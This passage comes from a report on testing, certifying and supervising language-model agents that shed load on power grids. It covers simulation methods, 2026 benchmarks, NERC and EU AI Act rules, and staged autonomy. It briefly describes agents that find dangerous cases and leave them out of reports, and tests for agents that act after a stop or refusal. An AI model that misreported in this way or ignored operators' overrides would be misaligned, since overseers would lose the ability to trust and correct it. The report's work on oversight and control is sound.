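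The 19% is a best case because it assumes independent runs, and the runs in each stage are variations of a few saved ones. Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, measured the real error on a nine-node grid with two wind farms. They estimated the roughly 1 in 2,000 probability that generators would fall out of step after a short circuit. Splitting used 3,700 simulations and had a relative error of 33%, about twice what the formula for independent runs gives. Plain simulation with the same number of runs had an error of 69%, and 22 of its 100 repetitions found no failure. Plain simulation would have needed about 19,000 runs to match splitting, so splitting needed about a fifth as many, which is a useful reduction but far smaller than the ideal formula suggests.

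Liu and colleagues could also examine hundreds of failures instead of one or two. Most of the failures occurred when demand at one location was unusually low. An agent that shed load there might therefore make the instability more likely, and a test with only two failures would probably not have shown this.

Researchers have also used splitting to simulate whole cascades. Kim, Bucklew and Dobson (2013), in *Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts*, advance a simulated blackout stage by stage and resample at each stage. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes newer techniques that find the most probable path to an extreme event and then sample more and more heavily around it.

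All these methods depend on how the tester defines danger. If the danger score is the loading of the lines, splitting will steer the search away from an overvoltage like the one in Spain, which lightly loaded lines made worse. Testers should repeat the estimate with a separate score for each kind of emergency. They also have to treat a language model's random seed as part of the scenario, because the same emergency can end differently on a second run.

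### From simulator to live grid

No single test covers everything, so a utility should move the agent through a series of them. One uses an operator-training simulator, where operators practice in a copy of the control room. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real relays, controllers and communication links to a simulated grid. In shadow mode, the agent runs on live data, and the utility records its decisions without carrying them out.

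| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How often the agent fails across thousands of emergencies | Effects that the grid model leaves out |
| Operator-training simulator | Whether operators understand the plans, catch planted errors and can take over in time | Rare failures, since a crew can work through only a few emergencies a day |
| Hardware in the loop | Delays, lost messages, and conflicts between the agent and the relays | How customers' equipment and the wider grid respond |
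| Shadow mode | How the agent copes with live data, and which plans operators would refuse | What its actions would have done |
| Limited live use | Whether real commands have the predicted effect | How it behaves in emergencies beyond its permitted scope |

Simulator errors limit what a test can prove, however many runs it includes. Many cascade models calculate a series of steady states, and *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (2014) points out that the simplest of these do not capture voltage collapse or dynamic instability. Detailed dynamic models do better, but researchers have seldom used them for cascades because they take so much computing, according to *An Approach for Fast Cascading Failure Simulation in Dynamic Models* (Gharebaghi, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2022).

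A sensible compromise is to use a fast model for most runs and then repeat some of them in a detailed one. The repeated runs should include some that looked safe, not just those that looked dangerous, because the fast model's worst mistakes are among the safe-looking runs. If 300 randomly chosen safe-looking runs also turn out safe in the detailed model, the fast model misses a failure in at most about 1% of such cases. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would still take 3,000 detailed runs. The detailed model can also be wrong, so engineers can check it against recordings of past disturbances and should vary uncertain inputs such as relay settings.

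Engineers should also test how the agent handles bad sensor data. They can freeze a reading, delay it, change its units or replace it with a plausible false value, and then check whether the agent detects the fault and hands over control. They should do this during simulated emergencies as well as on quiet days, because a storm that brings down a power line can easily bring down a communication link too. Data faults and emergencies can therefore coincide more often than they would if they were independent. For example, if 1% of hours had a data fault and 0.1% had an emergency, independence would imply that both occur in only one hour in 100,000.

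Restoration needs as much attention as the cuts, since Duke's tool passed a test twelve days before it failed to reconnect customers. Besides full-scale cuts, the tests should include runs where a breaker sticks, where demand surges as customers return, or where testers shut the agent down halfway so that staff have to finish by hand. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can check the breaker controls. On the live grid, the utility can operate breakers on feeders that are already out for maintenance, or ask customers with backup generators to take part.

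Shadow mode is the best test of how the agent handles live data, but a weak test of its decisions. Suppose the agent proposes cutting 50 MW at 4:05 and the operators decide to wait. The live data then come from a grid where nobody made the cut, so the agent's later proposals don't show what it would have done after making it. To find out, testers have to copy the state of the grid at 4:05 and simulate the agent's choice from there, which reintroduces the simulator's errors. Even if the agent handles ten emergencies without a failure during a year in shadow mode, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

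Limited live use, starting with small battery commands, mainly tests whether the grid responds as the simulator predicted. If a battery command changes a line's flow by 3 MW when the simulator predicted 5 MW, engineers learn that the shift factor is wrong before the agent uses it to decide how many customers to cut off.

### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring method) for language-model agents in power engineering appeared in 2026. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on studies of how a grid behaves in the seconds after a fault. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about synthetic equipment records. The table compares them with the two benchmarks mentioned earlier.

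| Benchmark | Tasks | How it is scored | Best result | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trashchenkov | 41 kinds of small engineering problem | A program recalculates the physics | Average of 0.97 out of 1 on public cases and 1.00 on new ones | Currents wrong by a factor of 1,000; batteries outside their charge limits |
| Zhang and colleagues | Repairing a solar plant model; screening ten short circuits | Simulator tests and checks of the rules | 10 of 10 runs on each task | Adjusting the wrong settings until attempts run out |
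| Mylonas and colleagues | Finding the 20 worst of 1,035 double outages | A hidden program that has calculated all 1,035 | 30% of the worst 20 | Missing dangerous cases, or finding them and not reporting them |
| Wang and colleagues | 300 questions about 761 devices | A program compares each part of the answer with the known one | 74.2% completely correct | Comparing several devices |

The best agents have nearly mastered small, well-defined calculations. Trashchenkov acknowledges that his tasks barely distinguish the leading agents any more, and that they use grids of only a few nodes and no full simulator. The perfect scores in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* are also weaker evidence than they seem. Ten runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, and the screening task counted an agent as successful if it completed every stage without breaking the rules, even if it ranked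 the faults badly.

Agents did much worse when they had to decide where to look. In the double-outage test, the best language model, GPT-5.5, found on average six of the 20 worst cases, while a simple check of the most heavily loaded lines found ten. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger, although they had a redispatch tool. Stronger models have appeared since and would probably do better, but a dispatch agent should still run the simple check because it takes very little computation.

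The models also had difficulty comparing several devices. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered over 85% of Wang and colleagues' questions about single devices but only 48.7% of those that compared several, and the next best model got 13.3% of the comparisons right. Kimi K3 got only 2.7% right, even though it retrieved about two-thirds of the evidence for them. An agent that has to rank 200 feeders must make the same kind of comparison, so ordinary code should do the ranking.

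An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. In Trashchenkov's tests, GLM-4.6 scored 0.78 with one agent program and 0.44 with another. A utility therefore has to test the complete agent it intends to use, rather than rely on a vendor's score for the underlying model. Multiple-choice scores are even less informative. *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites results from EPRI in which leading models answered 83% to 86% of multiple-choice questions correctly but scored about 27 percentage points lower on open-ended technical questions. The paper's own benchmark covers 243 tasks in electricity market analysis, such as estimating a battery's revenue, and uses three language models as judges.

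The scoring program can also be wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's cases, three agents correctly located a fault in the same section of line, and the program marked all of them wrong. The program's checks had missed the error because the reference solution used the same faulty code. A utility should have a separate team write the program that scores its agent, and should inspect the test whenever different agents fail it in the same way.

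These benchmarks still test little of what emergency dispatch involves. One of Trashchenkov's 41 problem types covers switching and load shedding, but it requires only a single answer on a small grid. No published result shows an agent shedding load over several hours, sharing the outages, responding to an operator's refusal and restoring supply. The most useful idea to adopt is Mylonas and colleagues' "false-safe" rate, the share of dangerous cases that an agent leaves out of its report or includes without checking them.

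### A pass criterion

The utility should set the pass thresholds before testing begins, or its engineers may be tempted to set them just below the agent's results. The numbers here are a starting point for an agent allowed to shed load.

| Requirement | Example threshold |
|---|---|
| Average performance | Over 1,000 new emergencies, the total cost is lower than under current procedures, with 95% confidence. |
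| Worst cases | The upper bound on the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 emergencies in the detailed simulator. Engineers have fixed every failure that an opponent or stress test found, or removed the action that caused it. |
| Fairness | Over simulated years, outages in every district stay within the adopted sharing rule, and no district has more than twice the average failure rate. |
| Response to override | In 3,000 trials at random moments, no new command gets through after a stop or refusal. The agent does not ask for approval less often after being refused. Operators catch at least 90% of planted errors. |

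The agent has to meet all four requirements, because a lower average cost should not make up for ignoring a refusal. The average cost is still worth measuring, because an agent that never fails but always cuts twice the necessary load would pass the other three requirements.

For the worst cases, the estimate must be well below the threshold. If splitting gives a relative error of 38%, twice the ideal in the four-stage example, the estimate must be about 6 in 100,000 or lower for the utility to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10 in 100,000. This confidence covers only failures that the simulator can reproduce.

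Testing fairness across districts takes more runs than testing the overall average. If 3,000 failure-free runs are spread evenly over 50 districts, each district has 60, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% in every district would take 150,000 failure-free runs. The tests also have to simulate whole years, because the effect of a sharing rule that accounts for earlier outages can't be seen in a single emergency.

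Tests with operators will always be small. If operators catch 45 of 50 planted errors, the utility can be confident only that they would catch at least about 80% in the long run. This is another reason to have the approval gate enforce refusals, since engineers can test the gate thousands of times without an operator.

Allowing repeated attempts weakens any pass criterion. If an unsafe agent has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a vendor submits 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The utility should record every attempt, use new scenarios each time, and keep the failed runs for whoever certifies the agent.

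The threshold of 1 in 10,000 should remain for failures that the agent causes, where the grid would have survived if the agent had done nothing. When the agent tries to save the grid and fails, the utility could require only that it do at least as well as experienced crews on the same scenarios. Nobody has shown that human crews meet the stricter threshold, so requiring it in these cases might keep a better-than-human agent out of service. An agent that misses the stricter threshold may still be good enough to advise operators, as long as they can check its plans in the time available.

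## Certify the agent and supervise it in service

An agent that passes its tests still needs permission to act from an authority that can withdraw that permission. Neither North America nor the EU has a certificate designed for an agent that sheds load. A utility that used such an agent would still have to follow existing rules on operators, emergency plans, automatic schemes and software, and the EU's AI Act will add duties from December 2027. Most of these rules were written for people who make decisions or devices that take one fixed action, and an agent is neither.

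### What binds an agent in North America

NERC's standards become mandatory for the US high-voltage grid once the federal regulator, FERC, approves them. One of them, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities (which match supply and demand within an area) to staff their real-time positions with certified people. Alberta's version, AESO's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, takes effect in July 2029 and lists eight areas of competence, including emergency operations and voltage. A footnote in the 2011 version of NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* lets uncertified staff do this work under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it.

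The standard covers people, so an agent cannot hold the certificate. By analogy with the footnote, an agent that advises or waits for approval is like a trainee beside a certified operator, while one that acts alone has no direct supervisor. No regulator has adopted this reading. The standard also leaves out distribution staff, who opened the first feeders in New Orleans. An agent that took over their work would replace people who did not need a NERC certificate.

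Another standard, EOP-011-4, requires transmission operators to include in their emergency plans manual load shedding that they can carry out in time. As far as possible, this shedding must avoid critical loads and the feeders reserved for automatic relays. The plans must also identify and prioritize critical gas facilities. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP–011–4 and TOP–002–5* says that protecting the gas facilities that supply power plants is essential to reliable operation. These duties apply whether a person or an agent picks the feeders, but they do not settle how to share outages among everyone else. In its non-mandatory *Critical Natural Gas Guidance*, the Public Utility Commission of Texas expects each utility to develop its own criteria for ranking critical loads. An agent there could therefore follow a ranking that only the utility had approved.

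The rules for remedial action schemes come closest to a procedure for approving an agent. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets these requirements:

- Before a scheme enters service, its owner sends the design to the reliability coordinator, which has four months to review it. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds.
- At least every five years, planners check that the scheme still works, that it does not interfere with other schemes, and that the grid would stay stable if one faulty component set it off by mistake.
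- Within 120 days of an operation, or a failure to operate, the owner helps analyze whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it helped and whether it did any harm.
- The owner has six months to submit a plan for correcting any deficiency.
- The owner tests the scheme at least every six years, or every twelve if its failure could not contribute to a cascade or instability.

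A scheme requires a new review if the conditions it monitors, its actions or its logic change, except when a change to the logic only corrects an error.

An agent may not count as a remedial action scheme, because NERC's definition refers to predetermined conditions. Software that cuts a fixed block of load when a specified line disconnects clearly qualifies. But an agent that diagnoses the emergency itself responds to conditions that nobody predetermined, so its owner could argue that the standard does not apply. The agent would then get less review than the simpler software, even though it is less predictable. Until NERC or FERC settles the question, a utility should treat any agent that can act without approval as if the standard covered it.

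NERC's cybersecurity standards govern changes to control-center software. Utilities must record what runs on their important systems and authorize and document changes. For the most critical systems, they must also test changes before installation where possible. These tests cover security controls, so they would not show whether an updated agent still chose the right feeders. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, from a company that sells operator training, points out that the standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, it can replace the model without changing anything on the utility's computers, and the utility's records will list the same software as before.

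NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024, but it imposes no duties. In May 2026, NERC took much firmer action on data centers' electricity use. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) describes a Level 3 alert that NERC issued after large customers had cut their demand within seconds. The alert set out seven actions and gave utilities until 3 August to respond. A NERC working group also published a voluntary guideline on large loads, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*. NERC could use a similar alert to ask every utility which agents it runs and what they are allowed to do. A new standard would probably take much longer. NERC's board adopted its first standard on remedial action schemes in 2005, and FERC did not approve a version until 2017.

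### What binds it in Europe

The EU's emergency and restoration code, a 2017 regulation, requires every transmission operator to have a defense plan that covers load shedding and to review it at least every five years. The plan identifies high-priority users and the terms for disconnecting them. A national authority approves the list of these users or the principles behind it, so the ranking is subject to more outside control than in Texas. The code has no procedure for approving an agent that carries out the plan.

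The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of the electricity supply. The duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026. On 16 June the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them until 2 December 2027, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending regulation is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that standards and guidelines were still missing and that some countries had not set up their supervisory bodies.

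From December 2027, network operators that use high-risk AI must take suitable technical and organizational measures, assign qualified people to supervise it, report serious incidents, and keep records. Until then, the Act's general rules apply, such as the duty to promote AI literacy among staff, alongside existing energy and cybersecurity law.

The July amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless a malfunction would endanger health or safety. Bayern Innovativ counts systems for grid stability and switching as safety components, so an agent that opens feeders is almost certainly high-risk.

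Advisory tools are harder to classify. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contrasts AI that optimizes a factory's energy use with AI that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown. The law firm's test depends on the system's purpose and the consequences of a malfunction. By that test, a tool that ranks feeders for shedding should count as high-risk, even though a vendor could describe it as user assistance because an operator makes the decision. If the tool fails to account for a ventilator user on a feeder, and the operator has one minute to approve the list, that customer will probably lose power. The alarm software that failed in Ohio before the 2003 blackout also only gave information. A tool that drafts shift reports should not count as high-risk.

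The AI Act requires little outside scrutiny even of high-risk systems in this field. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance, without an independent body. The Act also exempts these systems from the fundamental-rights impact assessment that public bodies must carry out for most other high-risk uses. Under the Act alone, a utility could therefore deploy an agent without anyone outside the company and its vendor examining who would lose power.

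### Voluntary guidance and New York's audit

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most detailed official guidance for AI that controls physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with other US agencies and partners in six countries. It recommends limiting how much AI can control equipment without a human in the loop, and setting thresholds at which a system reverts to ordinary automation or manual control. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its commands from an operator's. Vendors should notify customers when they find a security flaw or signs that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

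CISA also encourages utilities to push data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI needs no persistent access to that network. This works well for an agent that only advises, but an agent that opens breakers needs a path back into the network, which an attacker could also use. Moving an agent from advice to action therefore adds a security risk even if the agent is unchanged, and the utility should review that move separately.

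As a first step, New York's Public Service Commission on 17 September 2026 gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Utilities must also disclose their policies, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The order covers any system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so it includes advisory tools that may fall outside the EU's high-risk category.

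An inventory can still omit the most important facts about a system. For example, a utility could truthfully list a "feeder ranking tool" without mentioning that the tool ranks households by their value of lost load. The commission could prevent this by asking for each system's objective, who approved it, and the strongest action the system can take without a new human decision.

Regulators still have time to set rules before many such agents exist. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, draws on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. It looks more closely at five uses, chosen partly for their maturity: renewable forecasting, security assessment, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management. Load shedding was not among them. The survey dates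 from 2022 and 2023, before most of the language-model agents now on trial appeared.

### License, protection scheme or product?

A regulator could license an agent like an operator, approve it like a protection scheme, or assess it like a high-risk AI product. These are proposals, since the existing procedures were not designed for an agent with authority to shed load.

| Model | What it would catch | What it would miss |
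|---|---|---|
| Operator license | Poor knowledge of procedures; bad decisions in drills | Software faults; errors that every copy of the agent shares |
| Protection scheme | Conflicts with other equipment; unsafe behavior after a single fault; unreviewed changes | Unfair outages; situations that nobody listed; operators who approve without checking |
| High-risk AI product | Missing documentation; weak data management; no plan for human oversight | Problems specific to one grid; anything the provider overlooks in its own assessment |

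The drills that go with operator licensing are its most useful part. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, from the regional reliability organization MRO, describes regular drills and simulator training for manual load shedding. After a real order, each utility reports how much load it shed. An agent could go through the same drills, and examiners could compare it directly with human crews. They would learn less from a written exam, because the leading models in EPRI's tests did much worse on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones.

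A license also covers one person, while 100 utilities might run the same agent. If 100 operators each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a rare alarm, about one will misread it, but 100 copies of an agent that share a fault may all misread it in the same storm.

Approving the agent as a protection scheme ties it to a particular grid and makes planners consider what would happen if it operated by mistake. The worst such mistake would be to send every command it can. An agent that controls 200 feeders with 10 MW each, for example, could disconnect 2,000 MW at once. If planners find that the area can safely lose only 300 MW of demand suddenly, software outside the agent should block larger cuts until the grid has had time to adjust. This cap should apply no matter how well the agent does in tests.

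The protection-scheme standard would need two changes. Its six-year testing interval is far too long for a language model that its vendor may replace twice a year. Its exemption for correcting errors is also unsafe, because retraining an agent to remove one mistake can change its other decisions, whereas an engineer can correct one relay setting without affecting the others.

Product assessment puts more responsibility on vendors. DLA Piper says that companies supplying models or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical help needed to comply. The amended Act also adds agentic AI to the categories in which an assessment body can seek official recognition. Since AI for critical infrastructure does not have to be assessed by such a body, a utility or national regulator would have to hire one voluntarily.

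All three models could have missed the fault in Duke's rotation tool. An exam on load-shedding procedures would not have revealed it. Product documentation might have listed the programs the tool depended on, and a review of changes might have found the update that broke those links, but none of the three models necessarily includes a test at full emergency scale. An agent that cut off the same poor district in every shortage could also pass all three.

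The protection-scheme process is the best starting point in North America, because it already has a reviewer, deadlines and a duty to investigate each operation. Regulators could add the drills used in operator licensing and the vendor documentation required by product law. The utility regulator should approve the agent's objective separately, since a reliability coordinator has no mandate to decide whose power matters most. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common assurance framework for agents in power grids, vehicles, computing and communications, modeled on the graded certification used for aircraft and cars, which requires stronger evidence for more dangerous functions.

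### What the certificate should contain

No authority issues a certificate like this one today. The entries are examples for a city utility.

| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Prepare feeder cuts of up to 300 MW for approval. Move batteries by up to 20 MW unless an operator objects. |
| Conditions | No more than two major lines out of service, and at least 95% of measurements up to date. |
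| Objective | The priority order, cost tables and sharing rule, with the date on which the regulator adopted them. |
| Test evidence | All results, including failed attempts, and a list of emergencies that the simulator cannot reproduce. |
| Override trial | Results for stops and refusals, and the share of planted errors that each crew caught. |
| Independent review | A report by a team that the regulator chose, which repeated some tests and added its own. |
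| Frozen version | A digital fingerprint of the model, prompt, tools, reward weights and settings. |
| Incident reporting | First notice within 24 hours, full analysis within 120 days, and vendor warnings on the day they arrive. |
| Suspension | The events that end the agent's authority to act, and the people who can suspend it at any time. |

The conditions correspond to an operational design domain, safety engineers' term for the range of circumstances in which a system is meant to work. Al-Refai and colleagues cite a road-vehicle standard that requires a system to detect when it has left this range and switch to a safe fallback. Unlike a self-driving car, which can pull over, a grid has to keep running. Severe emergencies are also the most likely to exceed the tested conditions.

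Suppose a third major line fails while the agent has 150 MW of customers disconnected. If the agent switched off, those customers could wait as long to be reconnected as Duke's did. The certificate should require the agent to start no new actions, follow the usual handover procedure, and mark any further advice as untested. The agent should also warn operators when one more failure would put the grid outside the agent's certified range, so that they can take over before the third line fails.

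Publishing the objective creates a security problem. CISA warns that network diagrams and equipment inventories are valuable to attackers, and a list of feeders ranked by importance surely is too. The public version can give the sharing rule, the costs by customer type and the simulated outage hours for each district, while the regulator keeps the feeder list confidential. The independent reviewer should check that the confidential list follows the public rule, and publish the result.

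A frozen version of the agent still needs current data, because feeder maps and lists of critical customers change constantly and an agent using last year's list would be dangerous. The certificate should name the inputs that may change without a new review and the range allowed for each. Any other change should suspend the agent's authority to act until the new version passes review.

The utility also needs to be able to keep using the certified version. If a vendor gives three months' notice before withdrawing a model and the review of its replacement takes four, the utility will have no certified agent for at least a month. Six months' notice would leave two months to fix any problems the review finds. Running the model on the utility's own computers would avoid this dependence on the vendor, and CISA advises utilities to ask vendors whether their products can work on site.

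### From shadow mode to limited autonomy

The stages below are also a proposal. An agent goes through them separately for each type of action, so it could be controlling batteries on its own while still only advising on feeders.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Gate to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Record its decisions | It has run through a summer and a winter peak, detected at least 95 of 100 inserted data faults, and produced a plan within two minutes in 99% of simulated emergencies. |
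| Advice | Recommend plans | It has met the pass criterion in simulation, and every crew has taken over successfully in a drill in which it failed halfway. |
| Action after approval | Send commands that an operator has approved | In 300 commands in a row, the effect was within 20% of the prediction. |
| Action unless stopped | Make small changes to batteries and generators after announcing them | In 3,000 commands in a row, it broke no limit and obeyed every stop. |
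| Limited autonomy | Make the same small changes without announcing them | None; the certificate comes up for renewal every year. |

If the commands are independent, these error-free runs of 300 and 3,000 commands put upper bounds of 1% and 0.1% on the error rate. At 20 battery commands a day, the longer run takes 150 days. A utility that sheds load ten times a year would need 30 years to collect 300 independent cases, so feeder shedding should stay at the approval stage unless regulators decide to rely on simulation alone.

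In Europe, utilities may be able to run some of these stages in a regulatory sandbox, an officially supervised program for testing AI. Every EU country must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027. The amended Act also allows more real-world testing outside sandboxes, according to DLA Piper. The transmission operator's duties under the emergency code still apply in both cases, so a trial that disconnected customers would have to follow the defense plan.

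### Supervision and suspension

A frozen agent can become less safe because the grid changes. A new data center may alter the flows on a line, or rooftop solar may make a feeder supply power instead of drawing it. The reviewer should therefore keep testing the certified version on new emergencies simulated with the current grid model.

Suppose the reviewer runs 20 such emergencies a week and suspends the agent after any failure it causes. An agent that fails in 1 of 10,000 emergencies would be suspended about once in ten years. If its failure rate rose to 1%, it would be suspended after five or six weeks on average, and at 0.1%, after about a year. Weekly tests therefore detect large deteriorations quickly, but they cannot replace a full new review after a major change to the grid.

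Some events should suspend the authority to act automatically:

- The agent's fingerprint does not match the certificate.
- A command gets through after a stop or a refusal.
- The vendor warns of a fault that could affect dispatch.
- Operators catch fewer than 80% of planted errors over a quarter.
- The utility misses a deadline for reporting an incident.

If a district exceeds its agreed share of outages, an investigation should come before any suspension, because a damaged line may explain the excess. The operator on duty, the reliability coordinator and the regulator should each be able to suspend the agent for any other reason. Only the authority that issued the certificate should be able to return the agent to service.

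A suspended agent can usually continue to advise. If the fault may affect its advice too, the utility should switch off everything except the independent record of open feeders. Operators need practice with both cases. After the 2003 blackout, investigators urged NERC to require training in recognizing and responding to abnormal behavior by automation, as FERC recalled in a rulemaking on operator training.

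After each real emergency, the utility can ask the four questions from the protection-scheme standard and two more about the agent: whether the outages followed the adopted sharing rule, and whether operators had the time and information to refuse its plans. The analysis should also cover the refused plans and blocked commands in the agent's log.

### Who answers for a bad decision

Existing law makes the utility and its operators responsible for what an agent does, even if the vendor caused the mistake. NERC enforces its standards against registered utilities and grid operators, so it could penalize a utility for an agent's violation but not the vendor. In many US states, a utility's terms of service also limit what customers can claim for an outage unless the utility was grossly negligent. Someone harmed by an agent's decision might therefore recover nothing from the utility or the vendor.

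The EU's new Product Liability Directive may make claims against vendors easier. It treats software as a product and does not require an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury and damage to personal property, but not a shop's lost sales. A claimant would still have to show that the agent was defective, which is difficult if it correctly followed an objective that favored other customers.

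Suppose an agent proposes disconnecting a feeder that supplies a clinic, an operator approves the plan within 40 seconds, and a patient is harmed. The cause could be an outdated customer list, a fault in the model, or a sharing rule that gave clinics too little weight. The operator could not have found any of these in that time. It would be unfair to hold the operator personally liable for a fault that was not visible on the screen, and operators who feared liability might refuse good plans.

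A better arrangement would make the utility answer to customers in every case. The utility could recover the cost from the vendor if the model was at fault, and the regulator would take public responsibility for the sharing rule. The certificate can support this by recording who controls each part. CISA also recommends defining roles beforehand to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. A compensation fund that pays without proof of fault would help people who depend on medical equipment faster than a lawsuit would.

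### Objections to certification

Regulators may not have the staff to certify agents. If a full review takes one person a year and 100 utilities want to use the same product, separate reviews would take 100 person-years. Assessing the common software once and then spending a month on each utility's version would take about nine. Vendors and utilities could pay for this through fees, as long as the regulator chose the reviewers. Any fault the shared review missed would reach all 100 utilities, so some of the time saved should go to a second team that works independently of the first.

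A utility does not need the newest model to rank feeders, but vendors may object that they cannot support an old one for years while their other customers move on. The utility can then choose a model it can run itself, or accept that a vendor's frequently updated model will be allowed only to advise. Some security fixes cannot wait for a four-month review, so the certificate could allow them after a quick test, with the agent temporarily returned to the approval stage.

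Certification also delays tools that could help people. Suppose an agent would save 500 MWh in each emergency, worth $5 million at $10,000 per MWh, and a utility has ten emergencies a year. A four-month delay then costs about $17 million. The collapse in the earlier example cost $1.2 billion, so the review is worth the delay if it has more than a 1.4% chance of preventing such a collapse. The delay probably costs less than this, because the agent can already advise during the review.

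Tools that only advise should have a lighter review, or utilities will put off using even those for alarm sorting and maintenance checks. An entry in a public inventory, a short test report and a duty to report serious errors would be enough for most. A tool that recommends whose power to cut needs the full review of its objective from the start. So does any tool whose recommendations operators nearly always approve within seconds, because in practice it is making the decisions.
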